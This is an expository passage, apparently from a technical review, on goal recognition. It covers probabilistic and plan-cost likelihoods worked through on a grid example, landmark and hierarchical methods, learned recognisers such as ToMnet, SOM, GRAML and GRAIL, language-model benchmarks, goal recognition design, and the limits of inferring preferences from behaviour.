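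The formula is also an approximation. A goal's likelihood should be the sum of the probabilities of all its plans that fit the observations, but the method compares only the best plan that fits with the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four optimal plans and one of them fits, the probability of the observed behaviour should be 1/4, but the formula gives 1/2.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, reached a similar method from psychology. They wanted to explain how people infer goals, and they built the likelihood one action at a time:

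```
P(O | g)        =  Πt P(at | st, g)
P(a | s, g)     =  exp(β · Qg(s, a)) / Σa′ exp(β · Qg(s, a′))
```

Here a_t is the action the actor took in state s_t, and Q_g(s, a) is minus the expected cost of reaching g if the actor takes action a in state s. Every action has a nonzero probability, and actions with a lower expected cost are more probable. As before, a higher β makes the actor more predictable.

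Working action by action requires more information than the planner-based method. As Ramírez and Geffner point out, the observer must compute and store Q for every action, state and goal, and its record of the actor's actions can't have gaps. Their own method allows gaps, but it requires actions whose effects are certain and a fully known starting state.

Baker and colleagues compared four accounts of what people assume about an actor:

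- it pursues one fixed goal;
- it may change its goal after any action, with probability γ;
- it may visit a subgoal on the way to its final goal;
- its goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards, so earlier moves don't count.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three marked goals. The experimenters told them that the dots were intelligent aliens. Each animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and the viewer chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were compared with it.

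The account in which goals can change fitted the ratings best, with β = 2.0 and γ = 0.25. A γ of 0.25 means the actor has about a 32% chance of keeping its goal through four actions, so old moves soon have less influence on the inferred goal.

One comparison shows that viewers took account of routes the dot could have taken but didn't. When the dot moved around a solid wall on a path that suited both A and B, viewers rated the two about equally likely as goals. Viewers who saw the same path around a wall with a gap, which gave a shortcut to B, rated B much lower. The model predicted this too, because a dot heading for B would probably have used the gap.

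Baker and colleagues chose β and γ to fit these ratings, which partly explains the close match. The match is also evidence about how people infer goals, and people can be wrong. Testing whether the inferences are correct would require comparing them with the true goals of unscripted actors.

### The grid worked through

This example reuses the first section's grid, with A at (6,0), B at (0,6) and C at (6,6), and assumes equal priors. The simplest likelihood to calculate is exp(−βΔ), where Δ is now the length of the shortest route to the goal that begins with the observed moves, minus the length of the shortest route of all. Ramírez and Geffner suggested this difference as a weight in 2009. Their 2010 likelihood instead compares the observed behaviour with the shortest plan that doesn't fit it, and has the form 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)).

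The actor moves right three times and then up once:

| Position | Extra cost for A | Extra cost for B | Extra cost for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | 6 − 6 = 0 | 12 − 6 = 6 | 12 − 12 = 0 |
| (3,1) | 8 − 6 = 2 | 12 − 6 = 6 | 12 − 12 = 0 |

At (3,0), A and C are tied. The move up to (3,1) favours C, because an actor heading for A would have to come back down. With β = 0.5, the likelihoods at (3,1) are exp(−1) = 0.37 for A, exp(−3) = 0.05 for B and 1 for C. Dividing by their sum gives C a posterior of about 0.71 and A about 0.26. With β = 2, C's posterior rises to 0.98.

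Both calculations use the same four moves, so the observer is more confident in the second only because it assumed a larger β. The moves don't show which value is right. To estimate β, the observer would need other trajectories from the same actor, or from similar actors whose goals it knows. If the actor is far from efficient, a high β can make the observer confident of the wrong goal.

The prior matters as much. Suppose eight out of ten actors in this grid go to A, one to B and one to C. At (3,1), the observer with β = 0.5 would now give A a probability of 0.74 and C 0.25. With β = 2, the observer would still consider C most likely, with a probability of 0.87.

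The choice of likelihood also changes the answer. The next table gives the posteriors of A and C under three likelihoods, again with equal priors. For the move-by-move likelihood, Q is minus the length of the shortest route that starts with that move. This is simpler than the calculation Baker and colleagues used.

| Likelihood | (3,0), β = 0.5 | (3,0), β = 2 | (3,1), β = 0.5 | (3,1), β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
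| exp(−βΔ), extra cost over the optimum | A 0.49, C 0.49 | A 0.50, C 0.50 | A 0.26, C 0.71 | A 0.02, C 0.98 |
| 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), the 2010 form | A 0.57, C 0.39 | A 0.66, C 0.34 | A 0.33, C 0.61 | A 0.03, C 0.97 |
| move by move | A 0.72, C 0.26 | A 0.88, C 0.12 | A 0.56, C 0.41 | A 0.21, C 0.79 |

Only the first and simplest likelihood produces a tie at (3,0), because it treats the moves as no evidence between A and C. The bottom edge is the only shortest route to A, but it is one of many ways to start towards C. Of the 924 shortest routes to C, 84 begin with three moves right, so an actor that picked one at random would start this way one time in 11. The 2010 likelihood gives 1/2 for C, while the move-by-move likelihood comes closest to 1/11 and, at β = 0.5, still favours A after the actor has turned upwards. Some other ties remain under any likelihood, because both goals predict exactly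 the same behaviour.

A posterior of 0.98 therefore depends on at least three things besides the trajectory: the prior, β and the form of the likelihood.

### Why the route can drop out

In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) studied actors travelling from one place to another. They first showed that the extra cost over the optimum almost always equals the 2010 cost difference. The two measures differ only when every shortest route to the goal includes the observations. Otherwise, the cheapest plan that doesn't fit the observations is itself a shortest route, so the measures are the same.

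The simpler measure takes much less computation because the observer can calculate the shortest route to each goal once, in advance, and no longer has to search for the best route that avoids what it saw. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain* (2018), a shorter version of this work, tested the idea on 990 problems adapted from standard path-planning benchmarks. On a representative subset, the simpler calculation was about 5 to 19 times as fast, depending on how much of the path the observer saw and which parts.

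The exceptional case never arose in those tests, and Masters and Sardina consider it unimportant. But in the grid it arises at the first move to the right, because every shortest route to A runs along the bottom edge. This is why the 2010 likelihood favours A at (3,0) while the simpler one gives a tie.

Their more surprising result is that the observer can rank the goals without knowing the actor's route. Let s be the start, n the current position and d(x, y) the length of the shortest route from x to y. The extra cost for a goal g is

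```
Δ  =  (cost of the route so far)  +  d(n, g)  −  d(s, g)
```

The cost of the route so far is the same for every goal, so it can't change their order. At (3,1), the difference d(n, g) − d(s, g) is −2 for A, 2 for B and −4 for C. Adding the four moves already made gives the extra costs of 2, 6 and 0 in the table above.

With the likelihood exp(−βΔ), the shared term cancels and the probabilities are unchanged. With the 2010 form of the likelihood, only the order of the goals is sure to stay the same, and only if the priors are equal. In the tests, using only the start and current positions always gave the same top goal as using the full record, but the probabilities usually differed.

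An observer can therefore calculate the ranking for every location in advance. Masters and Sardina give the example of an airport where staff know which door a traveller came in by. They wouldn't need to follow the traveller past the newspaper stand and the café, because a single sighting would be enough to rank the gates. They also derived a distance within which a goal is guaranteed to be the most probable:

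```
radius of g  =  min over other goals g′ of  [ d(g, g′) + d(s, g) − d(s, g′) ] / 2
```

For C in the grid, the radius is (6 + 12 − 6)/2 = 6, so C leads at every cell fewer than six moves away. For A, the radius is (6 + 6 − 12)/2 = 0, so even an actor standing on A could equally be halfway along a shortest route to C.

The result requires a known starting point and observations that each reveal everything relevant about the actor's situation. Location is enough for a traveller but not for a cook, who may have three dishes under way in the same spot.

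Masters and Sardina acknowledge that dropping the route also has a drawback, because the goals are ranked the same whether the actor walked straight to a gate or zigzagged between several others first. The move-by-move likelihood depends on the route. At β = 0.5, C gets 0.61 if the actor reaches (3,1) by going up and then right three times, but 0.41 if it goes right three times and then up.

### Counting landmarks

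Comparing plan costs requires planning for every candidate goal. Using landmarks, which are conditions that every plan for a goal must meet at some point, takes less computation. For example, for a robot to deliver a parcel to a locked room, it must hold the parcel and the room must be unlocked at some point.

Masters and Sardina describe a 2017 method by Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi that extracts each goal's landmarks from the model of the environment and compares them with the observations to eliminate goals that are no longer possible. A 2018 method by Vered and colleagues turns landmarks into probabilities by dividing the number of landmarks the actor has achieved for each goal by that goal's total. If the actor has achieved three of four landmarks for one goal and one of four for another, the scores are 0.75 and 0.25.

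These scores don't depend on β, and an actor can take detours without lowering them. However, they measure progress towards a goal, not how well the goal explains the behaviour. For example, a landmark that ten goals share raises all ten scores. Landmarks also exist only where the environment forces actors through particular steps. The open grid has none between the start and the goals, because an actor can walk around any cell, so (3,0) and (3,1) would provide no evidence. If a wall with a single door surrounded C, passing through the door would be a landmark for C.

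### Probabilities for tasks made of smaller tasks

Many activities have more structure than a walk across a grid. A cook chops an onion as part of preparing vegetables, which is part of making soup. A hierarchical task network describes such activities by listing the ways to break each task into smaller ones, down to single actions. Höller and colleagues built a goal recogniser that uses these networks in 2018, but it returns a single goal without a probability.

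In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues published what they believe is the first planning-based method to combine this kind of hierarchy with Bayes' rule. Its likelihood describes how a goal leads to observations in three stages:

1. The actor breaks the goal into actions. At each step it prefers cheaper ways of doing so, to a degree set by β.
2. It carries out the actions in some permitted order, choosing at random among those it can do next.
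3. The observer sees some or all of the actions done so far, without knowing how much of the plan is complete.

Adding up the probabilities of every possible plan would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues, like Ramírez and Geffner, instead divide the probability of the best plan that fits the observations by the probability of the best plan overall. In practice, a planner supplies the lowest-cost plans, which may not be the most probable.

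Comparing each goal with its own best plan corrects a flaw in the 2018 recogniser, which picks the goal with the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations. Suppose the best plan for soup has a cost of 10, but the best soup plan that fits the observations has a cost of 12. The best plan for stew has a cost of 13 and fits the observations. The 2018 recogniser chooses soup because 12 is less than 13. The new method can favour stew, because a cook making soup would have had to choose a plan with a higher cost than necessary.

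Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a kitchen domain with more than 1,000 possible meals. The table shows how often each recogniser was right when given every action up to a certain point in the plan.

| Share of the plan seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 recogniser, its one answer | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| Three-stage method, top answer | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
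| Three-stage method, true goal in top three | 19.8% | 71.8% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Three-stage method, true goal among its five candidates | 22.3% | 72.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

The new method's top answer was better than the other method's early on and worse later. Its top three answers were better throughout, but that comparison allows it three guesses and the other method only one. The new method was also slower, averaging 23.9 seconds per problem compared with 5.1. When the experimenters removed a fifth of the observed actions at random, its top answer was only slightly better at 20% of the plan and was 20 percentage points worse at 80%.

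The late losses probably come from the assumptions about the actor. The plans in this test were the most efficient available, while the three-stage likelihood models a less efficient cook. Zhang and colleagues also tried the likelihood exp(−βΔ) with β = 1, which fits efficient behaviour better. With it, the top answer was right 91.3% of the time after 80% of the plan had been observed.

The second domain was Monroe. After a tenth of the plan, the new method ranked the true goal in its top three 65% of the time, while the older recogniser's single answer was right 30% of the time. Both reached 100% by three tenths of the plan. Zhang and colleagues had left out the problems that took the older recogniser longest to solve.

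In principle, the method can also handle actions unrelated to the goal, which the 2018 recogniser can't. When Zhang and colleagues added one unrelated action with milk to a record of somebody cooking spaghetti carbonara, the 2018 recogniser inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. Their own method would keep carbonara as a possibility, but they couldn't test this directly because they had no planner that could insert unrelated actions into a plan.

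To save time, the method computes posteriors only for a shortlist of candidate goals, at most five in these tests. In the kitchen domain, after the first fifth of the plan had been observed, the shortlist omitted the true meal in more than three quarters of cases, so the posteriors covered only wrong meals.

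## Recognisers that learn from examples

The methods in the previous section require someone to specify which actions are possible, how much time or other resources each one uses, and how strongly the actor prefers plans that use less. A learned recogniser replaces some or all of this specification with examples. Usually the examples are trajectories from actors whose goals are known, and training adjusts a neural network's parameters until it can tell the goals apart.

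The observer still relies on an assumption about how actors choose, but the assumption now comes from the examples. Suppose every example actor heading for C in the grid climbed first and then walked right. A recogniser trained on them will treat three moves to the right as strong evidence against C, whereas under the simplest cost-based likelihood those moves don't favour either A or C over the other. The learned recogniser will be more accurate if the next actor shares the habit, but will assign high confidence to a wrong goal if that actor walks right on its way to C. Its reliability therefore depends on whether it faces a new individual of a familiar kind, a new kind of actor or a new goal.

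### ToMnet and its successors

An early design came from Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Their system, ToMnet, learns from many actors how to form expectations about one it has never met. It has three parts:

1. The character network turns each of the actor's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors up. The sum reflects lasting traits, such as which object the actor prefers.
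2. The mental-state network takes in the current episode so far, along with the character vector, and outputs a vector for the actor's present state of mind.
3. The prediction network combines both vectors with the current state of the world. It outputs probabilities for the actor's next action and for the object it will end up taking, and a map of where it is likely to go.

The three networks are trained together. After training, their parameters encode what the actors in the training set have in common, which works like a prior, and the character vector encodes what is particular to the actor being observed.

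In one experiment, actors moved through 11×11 grids with four objects. Most valued one object far above the rest and lost 0.01 reward per move, but one in five lost 0.5 per move and so usually took whatever was closest. ToMnet learned to tell which kind an actor was from one of its past episodes. If the actor had passed up closer objects for an orange one, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the orange object again from any starting point. If it had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would generally do so again. Nobody had written a formula to separate the actor's preferences from its movement penalty.

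ToMnet also learned to predict the behaviour of actors with mistaken beliefs. In another experiment, the actors could see only the 5×5 area around them and had to visit a subgoal before taking their preferred object. Sometimes the objects swapped places while the actor was at the subgoal. ToMnet's input included every swap, yet it predicted that an actor that hadn't seen the swap would act as if the object were still in its old place, even when its training had included no swaps. A recogniser that assumes the actor knows everything the observer knows could treat a walk to the old place as evidence that the actor wanted whichever object was now there.

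Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on 120 actors that it had not met in training. These were new individuals, but they belonged to the same three kinds as the training actors and preferred the same four objects. A simpler experiment tested a new kind of actor. Each actor chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. The experimenters drew these from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how evenly an actor spreads its choices. An ideal Bayesian observer that has seen an actor take an action once expects it to take the same action next time with probability

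```
(1 + α) / (1 + 5α)
```

The probability of a repeat is 0.96 for α = 0.01, where most actors nearly always repeat themselves, and 0.25 for α = 3. ToMnet came close to the ideal observer for the population it had trained on, but it predicted actors from other populations less well. An observer trained on the repetitive actors would be 96% sure of a repeat, but the more varied actors repeat themselves only a quarter of the time. Training on a mixture of both populations solved the problem, though only for the kinds of actor in the mixture.

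ToMnet's vectors are hard to interpret, and an observer can't easily change one belief and see how the prediction changes. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with separate outputs for preferences and beliefs. In the simulation, pedestrians walk to one of 24 places and may wrongly believe that some of them are closed. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten past walks. It estimates their beliefs by comparing those walks with five recent ones, because somebody who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it has closed. It then predicts the destination using only these estimates and the current path. Marking a place as closed in the estimated beliefs lowered its predicted probability, as it should, although Doering and colleagues describe the effect as complex.

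Their network predicted destinations better than networks not trained on beliefs and preferences. However, they treat a hand-written Bayesian planner as the approximate upper limit on performance, because the simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest path, as the planner assumes. A learned model improves little on a hand-written one that is already right. The network also needs a fixed list of destinations, and it trains on the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, which real-world data do not contain.

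### Self Other-Modeling

An observer that can already pursue the candidate goals itself can also learn from examples of its own behaviour. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling (SOM), in which an agent estimates what its own goal would have been if it had acted as the other agent did.

The agent has one policy network, which takes a position and two goals as input. It uses the network in two ways:

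```
to act:    policy(own position,    own goal,        other's estimated goal)
to infer:  policy(other's position, candidate goal,  own goal)
```

At the start of an episode, the observer gives every candidate goal equal weight. Each time the other agent acts, the observer runs its own network from that agent's position and adjusts the weights to make the observed action more probable, leaving the network itself unchanged. It does this ten times, then acts on the goal with the most weight. The calculation assumes that the other agent knows the observer's goal, although in these games neither agent can see the other's goal.

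Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM in three small grid games. In the coin game, two partners each had a secret colour and lost points for collecting coins of the colour that belonged to neither. In the recipe game, rivals competed for ingredients, with only enough for one of them. In the door game, one partner had to stand on a switch to hold open the door to the other's goal. The agent inferred the right goal, and kept that inference until the end of the game, in about 60–80% of episodes. In the recipe game, it won about 75–80% of the time against agents without an explicit model of their opponent's goal, but lost by a large margin to an agent that had been told its opponent's goal.

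The method depends on the two agents being alike, because the observer's only example of an actor is itself. Reinforcement learning may settle on one way of doing a task even when others are just as good. Suppose the observer has learned to reach C in the grid by moving up first, and it sees another agent set off to the right, also towards C. The observer would move right along the bottom edge only if its own goal were A, so it infers A and may not revise this until the other agent turns upwards. It also has little experience of heading for C from the bottom edge, so its network's output there is unreliable.

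Differences in ability cause the same error. A robot with wheels takes a ramp because it can't use the stairs. An observer with legs looks for a goal that would have made the observer take the ramp, and may settle on something at the bottom that the robot is only passing. More observations don't necessarily help, since the observer misreads each of them in the same way.

The door game shows a milder form of this dependence. An agent could interpret its partner only after it had learned both roles, walking to a goal and standing on a switch. Inference took longer than in the other two games, and SOM's advantage was smaller. Raileanu and colleagues did not test agents with different actions or rewards, or partners first met after training, leaving these cases to future work. The way self-modelling works gives reason to doubt it with unlike agents, but the experiments did not measure such a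 failure.

### GRAML: comparing trajectories with each other

ToMnet and SOM both train with a fixed set of possible goals. Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, wanted a recogniser that could accept new goals without new training, such as a kitchen robot whose recipe book gains a page. Instead of learning to name goals, their system learns to judge whether two trajectories lead to the same goal:

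1. Before it knows which goals it will have to recognise, GRAML picks some base goals spread over the environment and trains agents to reach them.
2. It pairs up the agents' trajectories, with random parts removed, and labels each pair 1 if both lead to the same goal and 0 if they don't.
3. Two copies of one recurrent network, with the same parameters, turn the trajectories in a pair into vectors v and w. Training adjusts the parameters so that the similarity score below matches the label.
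4. When a new set of goals arrives, GRAML needs at least one example trajectory for each. An expert or a planner can provide it, or a policy trained to reach many goals.
5. To recognise a goal, GRAML turns the observed trajectory into a vector and returns the goal whose examples are most similar on average.

```
similarity(v, w)  =  exp(−Σi |vi − wi|)
```

Vectors that differ by 0.1 in total have a similarity of 0.90, and those that differ by 2 have a similarity of 0.14. The scores for different goals don't add up to 1, so they aren't a posterior, and they leave out the priors.

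Shamir and Mirsky compared GRAML with GRAQL and DRACO, which train a policy for each goal by reinforcement learning and then check which policy the trajectory resembles. GRAQL works with discrete actions and DRACO with continuous movement. The table shows accuracy with three to nine candidate goals when the recogniser saw either the first part of a trajectory or all of it. GRAML's figure comes first in each cell.

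| Environment | Compared with | 30% seen | 50% seen | 70% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid mazes | GRAQL | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
| Continuous mazes | DRACO | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Parking a car | DRACO variant | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.89 / 0.71 |
| Robot arm | DRACO variant | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

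The standard deviations are around 0.2, so many of these differences are too small to rank the methods. The older methods had trained on the goals they were asked to recognise, while GRAML had a single example of each. GRAML's clearest advantage is speed. In the parking task, it adapted to a new set of goals in 36 seconds, whereas DRACO needed ten hours for a set of five.

GRAML is therefore good at recognising new goals, but Shamir and Mirsky warn that the network may not recognise goals in parts of the environment that no base goal led an agent through. In the parking task, accuracy rose with the number of base goals and fell as the list of candidates grew. A version trained on 20 base goals also generalised better than one trained on five.

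GRAML's tests also included some variety among actors. In the continuous environments, the test agents had learned by different algorithms from the agents that supplied the training trajectories, so their habits differed. But all of them had learned to reach the goal for the same kind of reward. An actor that prefers scenic routes would differ more, and the tests did not include one.

### GRAIL: one imitation policy per goal

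*GRAIL* uses a scenic route as its motivating example. A person can reach the grocery store by walking east and then north or north and then east, but always starts north because that route passes a park. The office is to the south-east. If the person sets off east, a recogniser that considers only path length can't tell whether they are going to the store or the office, but an observer who knows their habits should expect the office.

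GRAIL learns such habits from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of actors pursuing each candidate goal. It trains a policy π_g for each goal g to imitate the demonstrations. It then runs every policy on the states in the observed trajectory and measures how far the policy's actions are from the actor's:

```
score(g)  =  −(1/T) Σt ‖πg(st) − at‖²
```

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action the actor took, and T is the number of steps seen. The recogniser picks the goal with the highest score. Like GRAML's similarity, the score is not a probability.

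The experiments used three imitation-learning methods. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated action in each state. GAIL trains the policy against a second network, which learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. AIRL works similarly but also learns a reward function that would explain the demonstrations.

One test modelled the park example as a 9×9 grid with two goals. The recognisers received the first 20–40% of each trajectory. All three versions of GRAIL achieved a perfect F1 score of 1, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The F1 score combines how often a recogniser is right when it names a goal with the share of that goal's trajectories it identifies.

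Tests with two, four and six goals used the same grid. Optimal actors took the shortest path, and suboptimal actors followed that path but made needless about-turns before each move. The table gives F1 scores for GRAQL, cloning and GAIL. AIRL scored slightly below GAIL in every condition.

| Goals | Seen | GRAQL, optimal | Cloning, optimal | GAIL, optimal | GRAQL, suboptimal | Cloning, suboptimal | GAIL, suboptimal |
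|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
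| 6 | 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

GRAQL still had the best scores for optimal actors with two or four goals, and it beat cloning in all nine optimal conditions. With suboptimal actors, GRAIL's advantage grew with the number of goals. The tests were small, with three test trajectories per goal in each of ten runs, and GRAQL's lead with two goals is well within the margin of error. The difference between GAIL and GRAQL with six goals and suboptimal actors is better supported. With 20% of the trajectory seen, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.67–0.75 for GAIL and 0.38–0.64 for GRAQL.

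In a second environment, a simulated robot arm reached for one of four targets, and the recognisers saw only the first 2% of each movement. When the experimenters added noise to the arm's actions, GRAIL beat DRACO by up to about 0.4. For the noise-free arm, the paper's introduction describes GRAIL as level with DRACO or slightly behind, but its results section puts all three versions ahead.

In each of these tests, GRAIL trained on demonstrations from the same kind of actor whose goals it then had to recognise. For the suboptimal tests, its training data included examples of the needless turns, while GRAQL learned only from rewards. The results therefore show the benefit of having labelled records of how a particular kind of actor behaves, but not whether GRAIL can handle unfamiliar departures from the shortest path. That would require training it on one kind of actor and testing it on another.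 If GRAIL were trained on people who love the park and then applied to somebody who doesn't, it would mistake a walk east to the grocery store for a walk to the office. The recogniser that considers only path length would do better in that case, because it would at least remain undecided.

Adding a goal to GRAIL requires new demonstrations and another policy, but the training can be quick. In the grid, cloning used seven demonstrations and about five seconds of training per goal, compared with about 300 seconds for GRAQL. Like other recognisers with a fixed list of candidates, GRAIL can't infer a goal for which it has no policy.

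### Language models

A language model might need no examples of the task, because its training text already describes how people cook, deliver parcels and stack blocks. In May 2026, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* tested this on four standard planning problems: stacking blocks, activities on a campus, delivering packages by truck and moving containers with dock robots. The prompt contained the domain's rules, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The model had to score each goal, with the scores adding up to 1, and then list the goal or goals that scored highest.

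The baseline counted what fraction of each goal's landmarks the actor had achieved. Problems had about 14 candidate goals on average. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of problems in which the returned list included the true goal. The second is the chance that a goal picked at random from the list is the true one. The second figure is more informative, because a recogniser can raise the first by returning a long list.

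| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8 / 39.4 | 69.0 / 63.7 | 98.8 / 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 / 27.6 | 76.7 / 54.3 | 96.9 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 / 14.9 | 45.5 / 32.1 | 78.5 / 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 / 16.4 | 36.4 / 22.6 | 44.8 / 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 / 3.0 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 24.5 / 23.9 |

With few observations, GPT-OSS included the true goal in its answer more often than landmark counting did, but only because it listed 4.9 goals on average instead of 1.3. An observer that had to choose one goal would have done better with landmark counting. When the whole plan was observed, GPT-OSS was slightly better for choosing a single goal. GPT-4o improved little with more observations. It tended to favour the first goal in the list, and its explanations often contradicted its scores.

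Surprisingly, the small open model GPT-OSS beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the experiments. This may be partly because GPT-OSS generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200. The prompt also asked for scores before reasons, so a model that did not reason beforehand had to give its scores before working through the problem. However, longer output did not always help, since Qwen generated even more tokens and often returned no answer.

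The prompt also did not mention that actions might be missing from the record. Some models noticed that the listed actions couldn't follow one another and concluded that the sequence was impossible. In one case, GPT-OSS responded by giving every goal the same score. The low figures for partial records therefore reflect the prompt as well as the models' ability to infer goals.

These models had no training examples specific to the task, but their training text covered the domains, and block stacking is especially common in it. Earlier work on planning found that language models did far worse when researchers replaced the familiar names of actions and objects with meaningless ones. The goal recognition study kept the familiar names, so it did not test how the models would do in an unfamiliar domain.

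Other systems use a language model for only part of the inference. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person build something without knowing the person's target. For each candidate target, a language model predicts what the person would do. A second query compares these predictions with the person's actual actions, and the result serves as the likelihood in a Bayesian update. This comparison still requires the language model to weigh the whole record of the person's actions, and GPT-4o had hardly benefited from a longer record.

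*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, from 2025, uses a language model both to propose hypotheses about an actor's preferences and to estimate how likely each action would be under them. Its list of candidates can therefore be open-ended, whereas GRAML and GRAIL return only goals for which they have examples. The model may still fail to propose the true goal. Because the model also estimates the likelihoods, an actor whose habits don't match those estimates can mislead this system as easily as it could mislead a system trained on the wrong demonstrations.

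## Goals that the same behaviour fits equally well

An observer with a complete record of an actor's moves may still be unable to tell two goals apart, because either goal would have led to those moves. This can happen for three reasons. The two goals may share their early steps, in which case the actor's later moves usually show which goal it has. The observer may not know how the actor turns its goal into actions, in which case no amount of observation is enough to identify the goal. When several agents interact, an actor may also choose a move because of what it expects the others to do, and an observer can mistake that expectation for a goal.

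### Shared early steps

In the grid from the first section, an actor heading for C can pass through A, so the observer can't be sure which of the two is the goal until the actor stops at A or makes a seventh move.

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, introduced a measure of how long this kind of ambiguity can last. Worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest sequence of moves that could begin an optimal plan for more than one candidate goal:

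```
wcd  =  max { length of q :  q begins an optimal plan for g
                             and an optimal plan for g′,  g ≠ g′ }
```

Despite the name, a high value is bad for the observer. The value in the grid is 6, because the same six moves right are the whole optimal plan for A and the start of an optimal plan for C. When actions differ in cost, the measure adds up costs instead of counting moves.

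Worst-case distinctiveness is a property of the environment, so a designer can calculate it before any actor arrives. It is the longest the observer may have to wait if the actor behaves optimally, which can differ from the typical wait. An actor that picks one of the 924 shortest routes to C at random makes only 1.7 ambiguous moves on average, but an actor heading for A always makes six. Later researchers therefore added a measure called expected-case distinctiveness, which weights the goals by their prior probabilities. With equal priors, the average for the grid is about 4.6 moves.

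### Changing the environment

Keren and colleagues intended worst-case distinctiveness as a measure that designers could reduce. Their 2020 survey, also called *Goal Recognition Design*, gives the example of an airport terminal where travellers enter through one door and walk to domestic gates on one side or international gates on the other. Travellers to either set of gates can walk straight ahead for four steps before they have to turn, so worst-case distinctiveness is 4. Placing a fountain just inside the door makes everyone turn immediately, which reduces it to 0 without lengthening any traveller's shortest route.

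The grid needs more changes. Suppose a designer bars upward moves from every cell in the bottom row except S, and rightward moves from the left-hand column from (0,2) upwards. An actor can still walk straight to A in six moves or straight to B in six. An actor heading for C now has to go up once and then right once, after which it can take any shortest route, so it still needs only twelve moves. The early moves now reveal the goal:

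- If the first move is right, the goal is A.
- If the first two moves are up, the goal is B.
- If the first move is up and the second is right, the goal is C.

Worst-case distinctiveness falls from 6 to 1, and the average from 4.6 to about 0.7. The worst case can't fall to 0, because an actor at S has only two possible first moves and there are three goals. To achieve this, the designer has to bar 11 moves, which leaves only 252 of the 924 shortest routes to C.

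These benefits depend on actors taking shortest routes. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) returned to the airport example and let travellers take up to two steps more than necessary. Worst-case distinctiveness rose to 6, and the single barrier no longer reduced it. It took three barriers to bring it down to 0.

The redesigned grid has the same weakness. If actors may waste two moves, worst-case distinctiveness is 8 in the original grid and 7 in the redesigned one. An actor can go up once, walk right along the second row, and then either go down to A or continue up to C. The redesign doesn't prevent this because its barriers block moves in only one direction. Solid walls in the same places would also block the way down to A, reducing worst-case distinctiveness to 3.

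Random outcomes also weaken the measure. The survey considers travellers who end up in the cell they intended only 80% of the time. A step to the right may be an accident, so it no longer proves that the traveller is heading for the gates on the right. Designers can respond by calculating the expected cost an actor incurs before it reveals its goal. They can also improve the sensors or require actors to do things in a certain order. An actor that wants to hide its goal can use the same calculations to find the route that keeps the goal ambiguous for longest.

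### Any behaviour fits any reward

Redesign can make an actor reveal its plan sooner, but the observer still has to assume that the actor is trying to get where its plan leads. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on that assumption. They describe an actor by two things: a reward function R, which records what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the actor's biases and mistakes. The observer wants to know R, but what it can learn from behaviour is the policy π, where

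```
p(R)  =  π
```

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that knows the environment perfectly and knows what the actor would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is simply to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

Suppose an actor in the grid heads for C from wherever it starts. At least four explanations fit:

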